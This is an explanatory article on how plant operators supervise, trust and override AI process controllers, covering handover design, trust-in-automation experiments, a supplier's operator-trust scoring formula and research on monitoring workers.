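A plant can also give the supervisor more time by starting the handover before the AI reaches its limit. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, has published an account of research on this problem in automated drilling. Rodica Mihai and co-authors at NORCE, a Norwegian research institute, studied systems that make their own decisions in complex situations.

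Drilling is hard to supervise because crews cannot measure everything in the well directly, and conditions can change quickly. Stopping the equipment does not always make the well safe. Öberg explains that the pressure of the drilling fluid is normally the first barrier against an uncontrolled release of oil or gas, and equipment such as the blowout preventer is the second. The crew has to maintain these barriers even when drilling stops.

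Mihai recommends a method called Safe Mode Management. When something unexpected happens, the software puts the operation into a temporary safe state instead of shutting it down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. This gives the operator time to understand the situation before taking manual control.

The same method would work for the exchanger. When the cooling valve reaches 90%, software could cut the feed by a fifth. If the heat produced falls in proportion, the valve closes to 72%, and the operator has days to find the fouling. Engineers have to design and test such a state in advance, and some processes may not have one. Bainbridge noted that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response, because no handover can be quick enough.

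The NORCE article illustrates the risks with three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller has too little insight to intervene in time. In the second, an AI controls the pressure in the well while the operator supervises without seeing the basis for its decisions. In the third, users of a planning tool built on a language model act on a faulty plan because they do not understand the tool's limitations. The scenarios show how accidents could happen, but not how often they do or how well Safe Mode Management prevents them.

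Havtil's account also recommends different information for different roles. People who run the operation need to see what the system is doing and how uncertain it is, while those in more supervisory roles need to understand its limitations. Systems from different suppliers may reach different conclusions about the same well, and Mihai wants software to flag such conflicts automatically. This would help an operator notice a conflict, but they would still have to work out which system was right.

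### Manual drills and the authority to stop

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. Live practice need not take much production time. If 20 operators each run the same column by hand for half an hour a month, the AI is off for ten hours, or about 1.4% of the month. On a hazardous unit, a simulator is safer, but it cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore advised teaching general strategies for extreme situations instead of specific responses.

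Drills also let managers measure response times instead of guessing them. An instructor could simulate the fouled exchanger without warning and time each stage. If practice cut diagnosis from six minutes to three, the intervention would take nine minutes, leaving one minute to spare. That margin is too small to rely on, so managers would know that the plant needed an earlier alarm or an automatic response. The people tested should include night crews and recent recruits, because the best operators' average time is a poor guide to how quickly whoever is on duty will respond.

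The case for drills rests more on what psychologists know about skill than on trials in plants that use AI. The 2014 meta-analysis cited evidence from earlier studies that experiencing a failure during training changes how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments it analysed included such training. It therefore could not show how far practice would reduce the harm from a breakdown.

Operators also need to know that they may stop the AI without asking permission, and that they won't be punished if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. If a stop costs €10,000 in lost production and the accident it might prevent would cost €10 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above one in 1,000. When the chance is one in 100, an operator should stop the AI, even though 99 of every 100 such stops will look needless afterwards. If managers judge each stop by its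 outcome, operators will learn to wait when they should stop the AI.

The experiments above did not test this remedy, but operators' telephone calls during the Yokkaichi trial show why it matters. If the exchanger's supervisor had to make a three-minute call to ask permission, a 12-minute intervention would take 15 minutes. A written rule can remove that delay if it names the people who may stop the AI and the conditions in which they must, and if drills include actually stopping it.

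## Why operators trust, distrust and override the AI

An operator who may stop the AI without permission must still judge when to do so. That judgement depends partly on trust, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, namely whether they leave the AI in control, follow its advice or override it.

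How much operators use an AI controller often doesn't match how much they trust it. An operator who trusts the controller may still run the reactor by hand because setting the controller up takes longer than the job itself. When several alarms are sounding, an operator may leave a distrusted controller on because nobody is free to take over. A log that shows the AI in control 95% of the time therefore doesn't establish that operators trust it, let alone that they should.

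Operators over-trust a system when they trust it to do more than it can. After the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators under-trust, or distrust, a system when they trust it to do less than it can, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See give both examples, and call the first misuse and the second disuse.

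An operator's trust can match a controller's average quality and still be wrong in most situations. Suppose the reactor's controller makes good decisions 99% of the time in steady running but only 70% of the time during start-up. An operator who trusts it equally in both will watch it too closely in steady running and not closely enough during start-up. Operators need to adjust their trust to the situation and to the function, since a controller that handles temperature well may handle pressure badly.

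### Faults in a simulated dairy

Much of the evidence on trust in process control comes from one simulated plant that pasteurises milk or juice. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) uses a rebuilt version in which milk flows from a vat through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output, cooler milk returns for another pass, and hotter milk is burned and wasted. The participant tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible by adjusting the heating and deciding whether to run the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

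*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with such a plant, part of the work that John Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. A fault in a controller lowered participants' trust most when it first occurred, and by a smaller amount over several later trials. Trust also recovered gradually, and according to Lee and See, its recovery in the 1992 work was incomplete even after the automation had become reliable again. If the fault persisted, trust fell until participants understood the fault and learned to work around it, and then began to recover.

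Trust depended on the kind of fault as well as its size. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one with no effect on the plant's overall performance. Lee and See add that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error. This is reasonable, because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% less than requested by asking for 11% more, but nobody can correct for a pump that is sometimes 3% high and sometimes 3% low.

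When one function of an automatic component failed, participants also trusted another function of the same component less, but their trust in an independent component did not fall. If a supplier presents twelve learned controllers to operators as a single "AI", one bad controller may therefore make operators trust the other eleven less.

Muir and Moray's participants used the automation they trusted and watched it less. Lee's fourth experiment likewise found more frequent checks on untrusted controllers. Checking less is efficient while trust is warranted, but it makes the next fault harder to notice after a long good record. However, people who trust readily are not always more careless. In one experiment that Lee and See review, participants who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of automation failures, against 18.7% for low scorers.

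Part of the 1996 work did not replicate in a later study. Muir and Moray had found that trust in a new machine rests first on faith, then on the machine's dependability and only later on its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of trust. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this single attempt as failed. In Jieun Lee's thesis, dependability was generally the best predictor, faults in the process-control task had a relatively small effect on trust, and error-free running afterwards could restore it.

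The replication mainly casts doubt on the proposed order in which trust develops. Trust still fell after faults and then recovered, but the later work suggests a smaller drop and a fuller recovery than the experiments of the 1990s did. The first replication study in the thesis had only twelve participants, all male students. Participants in all these experiments worked in a simulator where a mistake wasted only simulated milk, so operators responsible for a real reactor may lose more trust after a fault and regain less of it.

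### Trust minus self-confidence

In Lee's second experiment, participants' use of automatic control varied with both their trust in it and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the plant's three automatic controllers.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this into a model that runs step by step. Leaving out its random fluctuations, trust T moves at each step towards B, the operator's current belief about what the automation can do:

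T(new) = (1 − s) · T(old) + s · B

Self-confidence, C, changes in the same way with the operator's belief about their own control. The preference for automatic control is the difference

P = T − C

An operator switches from automatic to manual mode when P falls below −θ, and switches back only when P rises above +θ. Gao and Lee set s to 0.5 and θ to 0.27.

Suppose an operator of the 150 °C reactor trusts its controller at 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and their self-confidence stays at 0.7. P is 0.2, so the controller stays on. Then the controller develops a fault, and the operator's belief in it falls to 0.2. Trust drops to 0.55 at the next step and to about 0.38 at the one after. P is now about −0.33, and the operator switches to manual control.

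Engineers repair the fault, and the belief returns to 0.9. Trust rises to 0.64, then 0.77, then 0.83, and approaches its old level. But P cannot exceed 0.2, which is below the threshold for switching back. The operator, who left the controller on before the fault, now leaves it off indefinitely, even though it works as well as it did before and better than manual control.

Even this example is optimistic, because it assumes that the operator can see that the repaired controller works. Lee and See point out that people can observe automation that carries out actions only when they are using it. If nobody switches the controller on, operators get no evidence that could restore their trust. Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow, as one operator uses the automation and comes to trust it more while a colleague avoids it and never learns what it can do.

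Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran an orange-juice version of the plant in four-minute trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the four conditions. They had chosen some of the model's settings to fit those same data, so the figures measure how well it describes this experiment, not how well it would predict a new one. The model also reproduced participants' odd tendency to spend either all of a trial in automatic control or none of it.

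Half of the participants heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant, and the other half heard unrelated noise. Trust followed the automation's real capability more closely among those who heard the linked sound. This is consistent with a complaint from a process operator quoted by Lee and See. The operator used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uneasy when computerisation took those cues away.

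Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic aid that was modelled on their own performance and did exactly as well. *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, by Wiczorek and Meyer, notes that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so that person and alarm together detect problems less well than the alarm alone. The cause could be overconfidence or a lack of trust. Years of supervising an AI may make overconfidence more likely, because an operator who never takes over gets no evidence that their manual skill has faded.

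### Switching off advanced control

Operators were switching off advanced controllers long before any controllers learned from data. Boder's *Switching off* discusses why operators turn off model predictive control, which industries from oil refining to food now use, and how to prevent this. An old trade journal article, *Best practices improve control system performance* in *Oil & Gas Journal*, reports that advanced control was in use 86% of the time on average in a survey cited by Shell, and 77% of the time, or all but 84 days a year, in a study of ethylene plants.

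Operators can easily misread model predictive control (MPC). Suppose a reactor is at its target of 150 °C and the MPC cuts the feed because it forecasts that cooling water will run short in fifteen minutes. An operator who has learned to run one loop at a time sees the feed rate and production fall while the temperature is correct, with no visible reason for the change. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) describes a decision-support system designed for operators in this position. MPC at least produces a forecast that can be shown to operators. A learned controller may produce only a valve position, and engineers then have to run a digital twin alongside it to supply the forecast.

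Responsibility also affects whether operators delegate control. In a pasteurisation experiment that Lee and See review, participants could hand the pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same software ran it in both cases. Trust was a stronger predictor of delegation when participants thought they were delegating to a machine. One explanation is that people expect to share the blame with a colleague but to take all of it when a machine fails.

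Operators sometimes have good reason to switch off a controller, though the specialists who install these systems tend to see the operators as the problem. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) describes how, after vendors tune a system and leave, operators sometimes go back to old habits within months, or disable the controls after unfairly blaming them for an incident. Some incidents surely happen that way, but the Oil & Gas Journal article also reports that MPC and optimisation software commonly delivered only half of its original value within three years, and that plants abandon controllers that are troublesome to maintain. An operator who switches off a controller whose model no longer fits the plant is making a sound decision, but uptime figures do not distinguish that decision from one based on prejudice.

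### Liveline's score for acceptance

Liveline Technologies, a Michigan supplier, has tried to predict operators' objections to a controller before it goes into service. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run in several car-parts plants since 2023. The plants process polymers, with barrel temperatures and screw speed as typical inputs and melt temperature and part dimensions as typical outputs.

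Each product on each line has a pair of models. A digital twin takes 120 time steps of readings and predicts the next 30. A controller, trained against that twin by reinforcement learning, recommends setpoints. The system has more than 200 active pairs on ten production lines, too many to maintain by hand. Every week, software checks each pair and starts retraining if performance has declined, equipment has changed or enough new data has arrived.

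During retraining, several versions of the twin learn from the same data, and only the one with the best results on past production runs advances. Several controllers then train against that twin, and again only the best advances. If no twin passes after two attempts, or no controller passes, the line runs on PID. A PID controller also runs in parallel at all times and takes over when the learned controller is unavailable, proposes an out-of-range setpoint or is overridden by an operator.

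The score that picks the winning controller is

S = 0.3 R + 0.2 Cpk − 0.5 |Δ|

R is the controller's average reward. At each step, the reward formula subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the predicted output and its target, and another if the output goes outside its permitted limits.

Cpk is a standard measure of how comfortably a process stays within its limits. It is the distance from the average output to the nearer limit, divided by three standard deviations. If a hose must measure between 19.7 and 20.3 mm, and production averages 20.0 mm with a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, Cpk is 0.3 / 0.15 = 2. If the average drifts to 20.1 mm, the nearer limit is 0.2 mm away and Cpk falls to 1.33.

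Δ, which Liveline calls the operator-trust term, is the average difference between the setpoints the controller suggests and those the plant used. A policy (the controller's trained rule) loses points for departing from established practice, even when the departure would improve the product.

In a six-month evaluation at one plant, Liveline switched off the part of its policy score that accounts for operator trust. Operators then overrode 23% of the policies that went into service, although all of them had met the thresholds for accuracy and process capability (Cpk). Gu and colleagues conclude that the score must account for trust if operators are to accept the policies. They also report that learned controllers raised Cpk by 28% to 45% over an uncontrolled process and by 10% to 25% over well-tuned PID control, with no safety incidents that the company attributed to machine learning.

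### How much the 23% can support

The paper discloses that all its authors work for Liveline, which also funded the project, and that the figures come from Liveline's internal dashboards. It reports that the evaluation covered 15 policies, which is hard to reconcile with the 23% result, since three overrides out of 15 would be 20% and four would be 27%. The percentage may measure something else, such as a share of operating time, but the paper does not explain it.

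With three or four overrides out of 15, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 55%. The paper also doesn't report how often operators at that plant overrode policies with the term switched on, which is the most important figure. Even if they overrode none of 15 such policies, chance alone would put all three overrides in the group without the term about one time in nine, or all four about one time in twenty. The result is a reasonable hint that technical tests miss something operators care about, but it is too weak to show that this formula fixes the problem.

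Liveline searched for the three weights that best matched operators' recorded acceptance at one plant, then used the same weights everywhere. If the six-month evaluation took place at that plant, the score had already been fitted to the people who later judged it. The weight of 0.5 doesn't by itself show how much its term influences the outcome, because that also depends on the units of Δ and on how much each quantity varies among candidates. The paper specifies neither.

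The "uncontrolled" baseline for the Cpk improvement is a digital-twin simulation using setpoints from real production, not a line that ran without control. Tuned PID control already had an average Cpk of 3.05, which puts the nearer specification limit about nine standard deviations from the process mean. Unless a few outputs had a poor Cpk despite that average, raising it to 3.4 or 3.8 would prevent hardly any defective parts. Operators at such a plant have little to gain from an unfamiliar setpoint, so their reluctance to accept one may be rational.

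### What the formula rewards and forgives

The score can reject an improvement. In a hypothetical example, policy A stays close to what operators do now, while policy B controls the process better but uses different settings.

| | R | Cpk | \|Δ\| | Score without last term | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Policy B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

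B is technically better but loses when agreement is also scored. A rule that scores agreement would have taken points off the controller at Yokkaichi for the unexpected valve movements that staff there say people can learn from.

The formula can also miss the disagreements that operators are most likely to mind. It averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so opposite deviations cancel. If operators keep a barrel at 200 °C, a policy that alternates between 190 and 210 °C loses no points because its average difference is zero, while a policy that holds a steady 203 °C loses points for a difference of three degrees. As printed, the formula also averages across settings this way, so a temperature above normal practice could offset a screw speed below it.

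In the pasteurisation experiments, unpredictable errors damaged trust more than constant ones, which suggests the opposite ranking. Taking the absolute value of each difference before averaging would give the alternating policy a deviation of 10 and the steady one a deviation of 3. This would be a simple fix, but the weights would then need refitting.

A better argument for the term than Liveline's is that a digital twin learns mostly from settings the plant has used, so its predictions are least reliable far from established practice, where a controller trained against it is most likely to exploit its errors. Liveline's twins predicted the direction of change correctly 78% of the time on average. Some of the misses will have been trivial fluctuations in a flat signal, but large departures from established practice should still require justification when a policy is built on such a twin.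 On this view, the term measures how far the controller moves from the settings covered by the twin's data, and "trust" is a misleading name for it. Engineers could then relax the penalty as supervised trials supply data at new settings, instead of permanently holding the controller to past practice.

### When an override is information

Gu and colleagues treat an override as a failure of acceptance. The paper does not report why operators overrode those policies or what happened to the product afterwards, so the operators may have been right.

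Operators know things that no sensor records. An operator may reduce the steam to the reactor because a maintenance crew is about to shut a cooling-water line, or because the last delivery from the same supplier foamed. A controller without that information can pass every technical test and still choose the wrong setting. But operators may also override the controller out of habit, because they overrate their own skill, or because they dislike a setting that merely looks odd.

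Engineers cannot easily distinguish these cases using the plant's records. As in shadow mode, nobody sees what the AI's action would have done. Engineers can replay the situation in the digital twin, but the twin lacks the same information that the controller lacked. The operator's reason for overriding is therefore valuable evidence, especially if given before the outcome is known. Operators could select a reason in a few seconds from a short menu with entries such as "planned maintenance", "unusual material" or "doubtful sensor", and could do so after acting if time is short.

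The pattern of overrides can also help explain them. If 30 of the 40 overrides in a month follow a change of material and come from every shift, the controller probably lacks some information about the material. If 30 come from three people in varied conditions, attitude or self-confidence is a more likely cause, although those three might also be the most experienced people on the site. Talking to them would reveal more about the cause than another round of retraining.

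A lack of overrides doesn't prove that the policies were good either. If operators resisted 23% of the policies, they let about 77% run, and the paper gives no way to tell whether they should have stopped some of those too. A manager who sets a target of fewer overrides can meet it by improving the controller, making it imitate the operators, or teaching the operators not to interfere. Teaching them not to interfere would produce over-trust.

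### Trust that the system deserves

A plant needs measures that raise operators' trust where the AI performs well and lower it where the AI performs poorly. Measures that only raise trust are easy to find. In one experiment cited by Lee and See, false alarms had made people slower to respond to warnings, and a rumour that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect, even though the alarm itself had not changed.

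Telling operators the limits of a system has the most direct experimental support. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention more appropriately between the prediction and the raw data. Other experiments found that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and that those who expect perfection may abandon a system once they find a flaw. Operators of the reactor could be given a two-line notice that its controller was tested with feed between 5 and 25 °C and was not tested during start-up. Such a notice takes almost no effort to write, but it can list only the limits that engineers have found.

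A display of the AI's uncertainty could warn of some of the others if it varies with the situation. A confidence figure that reads 90% all year gives an operator no reason to look more closely on any particular day. The figure also has to be accurate, so that the AI is right about nine times in ten when the display reads 90%. The juice-plant experiment supports a related but different idea, which is to give operators a continuous sense of the plant's state. None of the experiments described here tested an uncertainty display on a learned controller in a working plant.

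Trial periods let operators see the system act while mistakes still have minor consequences. Lee and See report that an unreliable start leaves trust and reliance lower even after the automation improves. If a plant gives operators an immature version to collect feedback, they may trust and rely on the system less long after its faults are fixed. A few faultless weeks carry the opposite risk, because they can lead operators to trust the system far more than such a short trial justifies.

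Operators can practise supervising a controller that behaves badly. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes training for people who supervise MPC in air-separation plants, which split air into oxygen, nitrogen and other gases. A module called the "troublemaker" picks at random from ten modes of a simulated controller, nine of which make wrong decisions. The trainee watches the controller's moves and decides whether to keep trusting it or take over before the safety alarms sound. Few other kinds of training exercise this judgement, which supervisors need. But real controllers are not wrong nine times out of ten, and a trainee who comes to expect that rate might override a good one too readily. Later sessions could make faults rare, which would also test whether trainees still notice them.

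Involving operators in design is often recommended, but there is little measured evidence that it helps. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, reviewed digital twins for making biological medicines and found that the work focuses on technology and often overlooks operators. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, drew on a core of 39 papers about adaptive manufacturing systems and concluded that workers almost never take part in the adaptive processes that affect their tasks. They covered only published research, so companies' own systems may involve workers more. Both reviews found a lack of participation, but neither measured how participation affects trust.

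Liveline used operators' judgements only as acceptance labels for setting three weights. Asking operators which conditions the controller must handle would draw on their knowledge as well as their preferences, and their answers could go directly into the approval tests. For example, an operator who remembers how the reactor behaved with a contaminated feed can describe a scenario that the engineers would otherwise have left out.

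After an error, the most useful step is probably a correction that operators can see. For example, engineers could tell them that the controller misread a slow thermometer, that it now hands over to PID when two thermometers disagree by more than 2 °C, and that they can watch it do so in a test that afternoon. A message that engineers have "improved the model" is less useful because it gives operators nothing to check. The experiments support this, since people adjusted to faults they understood and regained trust when the system ran without errors. Operators cannot watch a repaired controller that stays switched off, so they and their managers should also agree on a supervised restart, with narrow limits at first and the same freedom to stop it.

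Frequent retraining makes all of this harder. Liveline retrains each product's models 3.2 times a quarter on average, and 78% of retrained models pass their tests. If each of those goes into service, operators face a new version about every five weeks, and their trust is based partly on experience with versions no longer in use. A short notice listing what changed and the situations in which the new version acts differently would let operators watch those situations more closely. Engineers can write a better notice if they know why operators overrode the last version, but operators will give candid reasons only if they trust how their employer uses the record.

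## What the system records about operators, and how being recorded changes their work

When operators select their reason for overriding the AI from a menu, engineers get useful evidence about the controller, but the employer also gets a file on each operator. Any system that relies on human supervision has this problem, because nobody can check how well the supervision works without recording the supervisor. In *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein reviews management research on observation and finds a shift from people observing technology to technology observing people. In a control room with a learned controller, operators observe the AI while the system records what they do.

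### What plants can collect

Operator monitoring means using cameras, wearables or software logs to record what operators do or their bodily state. Each kind of record below has a safety or control purpose, but an employer could also use it to infer other things about the operator.

| Record | Safety or control purpose | What else an employer could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, alarm acknowledgements and overrides | Reconstructing incidents, timing handovers, finding where the AI performs badly | Who responds slowly, who disagrees with the AI, who was away from the desk |
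| Camera images | Keeping people out of a robot's path, spotting strained postures | Pace of work, length of breaks, an injury the worker has not mentioned |
| Location | Finding people after an accident | Time in the toilet, who meets whom |
| Wearables that measure movement, skin temperature or grip | Warning of heat strain or physical fatigue | Illness, declining strength |
| Gaze, pupil size and heart rate | Checking whether an operator saw an alarm, estimating mental workload | Stress, inattention, a medical condition |
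| First-person video and hand movements | Training new staff, building AI assistants, teaching robots | How to do the job without that worker |

Control systems usually store logins, alarm acknowledgements and mode changes, so a plant can start monitoring its operators without buying equipment. The other records need sensors, which vary in quality. According to Pereira and colleagues, software can estimate a worker's joint angles from one or two ordinary cameras or smartphones and score how much strain a posture causes. In one study they review, a team used recorded video to find high-risk tasks and gave them to collaborative robots, which reduced ergonomic stress by 13%. That system tracked one worker and analysed the video afterwards. Researchers have tested most such software in controlled conditions, without the moving people, changing light and blocked views of a real factory.

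Another team that Pereira and colleagues cite measured heart activity, skin temperature and movement in 43 workers at a real manufacturing site and used the data to predict several levels of physical fatigue. The predictions became much worse when the team applied a model trained on one demographic group to another. A plant that buys such a system may therefore get much less accurate warnings for some of its staff than for others.

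Mental workload matters more in a control room and is harder to measure. Pereira and colleagues report that no method yet measures it reliably across different workplaces. Eye trackers and brain-signal sensors need special equipment and lose accuracy when people move, so researchers increasingly rely on heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, two of the signals that students' watches recorded in the formaldehyde experiment. But a raised heart rate might mean that an operator is overloaded or has just climbed the stairs. This uncertainty does little harm if the signal only prompts a colleague to offer help, but much more if a manager treats it as proof that the operator cannot cope.

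Recordings of skilled work raise a different worry, that workers will be replaced. *IndEgo* (2025) is a collection of first-person recordings of industrial tasks, made so that others could build AI assistants that guide tool use and detect mistakes in a procedure. Its creators acknowledge that workers may experience wearable cameras and microphones as monitoring. They obtained informed consent, recorded nobody covertly and recommend that later users keep data to a minimum. *Wearable Smart Gloves for Optimization Analysis of Disassembly and Assembly* describes gloves that measure hand movements and slight forces, which video cannot capture accurately. Data like these could help a new employee or a robot learn a difficult assembly step. Workers who consent to being filmed for an assistant have not consented to training a replacement, though the same files may serve both purposes. *Human-Centric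 AI for the Manufacturing Industry*, by Rovelo Ruiz, Geurts and colleagues, includes the fear of replacement in a research plan for factories, which contains no findings yet.

An employer can learn more from combined records than from any single one. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that individually harmless data points can add up to a detailed profile that affects a person's access to employment. Suppose an operator logs in late on several Mondays, acknowledges alarms more slowly than before and has a higher resting heart rate. A manager who sees these records together might suspect a drinking problem when the actual causes are a sick child and a new prescription.

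### One log for safety and for discipline

The supervisor of the fouled heat exchanger needed nine minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault and cut the feed. Deciding whether a handover can work requires knowing how long each of these stages takes, which can be learned only by timing a person. After an accident, investigators also need to know which alarms were on the screen, when the operator switched to manual and what the AI was doing at the time. Without this information, they cannot tell a bad display from a bad controller or an impossible deadline. But a manager who sees only "nine minutes to respond to a high-temperature alarm" could take this as evidence that the operator was slow.

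Override counts are especially easy to misuse. The reactor's controller makes good decisions 99% of the time in steady running, but only 70% of the time during start-up. Suppose that in one month Anna supervises 30 decisions during start-up and 100 in steady running, while Ben supervises 200 in steady running. If both override every bad decision and no good ones, Anna will override about ten times and Ben twice. A manager who compares the totals will see that Anna made five times as many overrides as Ben, although neither made a mistake.

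*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines how organisations that have to account for algorithmic systems in general rearrange work to produce records, and how employees then adjust their behaviour to those records. Its survey covered 100 professionals in 21 countries who use, build or manage such systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically records information about its system, and 74% said it keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance.

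Twenty-two per cent of respondents said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and many described this as an improvement, such as taking more care with customers' details. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the records. One said that people altered large amounts of data before an audit to meet their targets and changed it back afterwards. Only 18 per cent of respondents considered the possible reuse of data a concern.

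These respondents came from an online panel, had experience of software development and often worked in commerce, professional services or finance. They also reported what they had seen others do, so the figure of 23 does not mean that 23% of employees resist being recorded. The survey does show that records kept for accountability can become less accurate because people know about them. If a plant disciplines operators based on its override log, the log may become less useful for investigating accidents.

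### A curtain around the production line

The strongest evidence from a factory is more than a decade old and does not involve AI. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a plant in southern China where 14,000 employees made mobile phones and related devices. Managers could see across factory floors the length of several football fields, and coloured hats identified each person's role. Three Chinese-born students worked on the assembly lines for a month without their co-workers knowing they were researchers.

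Co-workers soon taught the researchers two ways of doing the job. One followed the posted instructions, for when a manager or customer came near, and the other was quicker. One researcher learned to attach bar-code stickers by a method she considered at least four times as fast as the official one. Operators hid such methods because explaining them took time and might lead to trouble. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty. A researcher on one line reported that a supervisor wrote an output of 240 units on the public board each hour without checking the computer.

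Bernstein then returned to run an experiment that was meant to make work more visible, but an operator remarked that the team could be much more productive behind curtains, so Bernstein tested that idea instead. Two randomly chosen production lines operated behind curtains for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so Bernstein had four "line-shifts" to compare with 28 others making nearly the same product, a data card for wireless internet.

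| | Before the curtains | After the curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Four line-shifts behind curtains | 216.0 defect-free units an hour | 240.0 |
| 28 line-shifts in open view | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Output rose by 24.0 units an hour on the curtained lines and fell by 0.9 on the others, so the simplest estimate of the effect is a gain of 24.9 units, or about 12%. Estimates that allow for differences between lines and days are as low as 14.5 units, or about 7%. The most cautious analysis, which uses only one average before and one after for each line-shift, gives a gain of 21.2 units, with a plausible range from about 2.5 to 40. The effect is therefore fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain because only two physical lines had curtains.

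People sometimes work harder because they know they are in a study. Bernstein checked for this with the night shift, which believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. Night output rose even more than day output. The crews swapped shifts about once a month, which weakens the check, but workers were also on a flat wage and had little financial reason to produce more. In interviews, they attributed the gain to being able to fix small problems, try out ideas and avoid interruptions. They began to help at neighbouring stations when work piled up, although the rules discouraged this.

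The curtains prevented managers from watching how individuals worked, but engineers could still follow each line's output on their computers throughout. The experiment therefore supports measuring a team's results while leaving its members some privacy, and gives no reason to stop collecting process data.

Bernstein's study supports privacy less strongly in hazardous work. He measured defect-free output, and some of the hidden practices involved cutting the fingertips off protective gloves. Operators said that their shortcuts caused no quality or safety problems, and they may have been right about assembling data cards. In a chemical plant, a safety engineer would want to know about a similar shortcut before it caused an accident. However, the factory's open floor had not revealed the operators' shortcuts.

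### Evidence from call centres and experiments

Most research on electronic monitoring comes from offices, call centres and laboratories. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis. It reports each result as a correlation, which is 0 if monitoring and the outcome are unrelated and 1 or −1 if they are perfectly related.

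| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or wasting resources | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. The result for performance is more striking, since employers commonly justify monitoring as a way to improve it. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) also found more stress and no evidence of better performance, in 94 samples with 23,461 people. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

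The averages also combine very different kinds of monitoring. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, the correlation with stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratories, which suggests that short experiments miss some of the harm. The correlation with job satisfaction was −0.25 when monitoring was combined with performance targets and −0.08 when it wasn't. The correlation with stress was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave people feedback and −0.02 when it didn't. These comparisons rest on fewer studies, and some of the ranges overlap. Still, adding an override target to a plant's log would be one of the less promising designs.

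Some field evidence favours monitoring. *The Invisible Eye* reports two field studies, the second in two call centres. In the first, employees whose calls were assessed at shorter intervals did better on measures of call quality. Siegel and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.04 between monitoring and performance in field studies, although the range included zero. Call-centre employees, like control-room operators, sit at screens and follow procedures, but they handle many similar calls a day, so a manager can judge quality from a sample. A control-room operator may face a serious fault once in several years, and a good score on ordinary days reveals little about how the operator would handle it.

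Software may also provoke more resistance than a human observer. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked 157 students to think up ideas for a theme park during a video call. Some believed an AI was monitoring them, others a research assistant. After three minutes, both groups received a message that they were not producing enough ideas. In the AI group, 30.9% later criticised the monitoring, against 6.6% in the other group. Working alone afterwards, students in the AI group produced an average of 6.1 ideas, against 8.4 in the other group. A second experiment with 117 participants made the two conditions more alike, and the gap narrowed to 6.2 against 7.7. Neither experiment included an unmonitored group, so they do not measure the effect of monitoring itself.

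In a further experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. When the purpose of monitoring was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person. When its purpose was to help them develop, this difference disappeared, and they expected more autonomy overall. Telling workers that monitoring is for their development could therefore be an inexpensive remedy for employers, but only if it is true. Participants imagined the job for only a few minutes, so the experiment could not test how workers react when they learn that "development" data influenced a dismissal.

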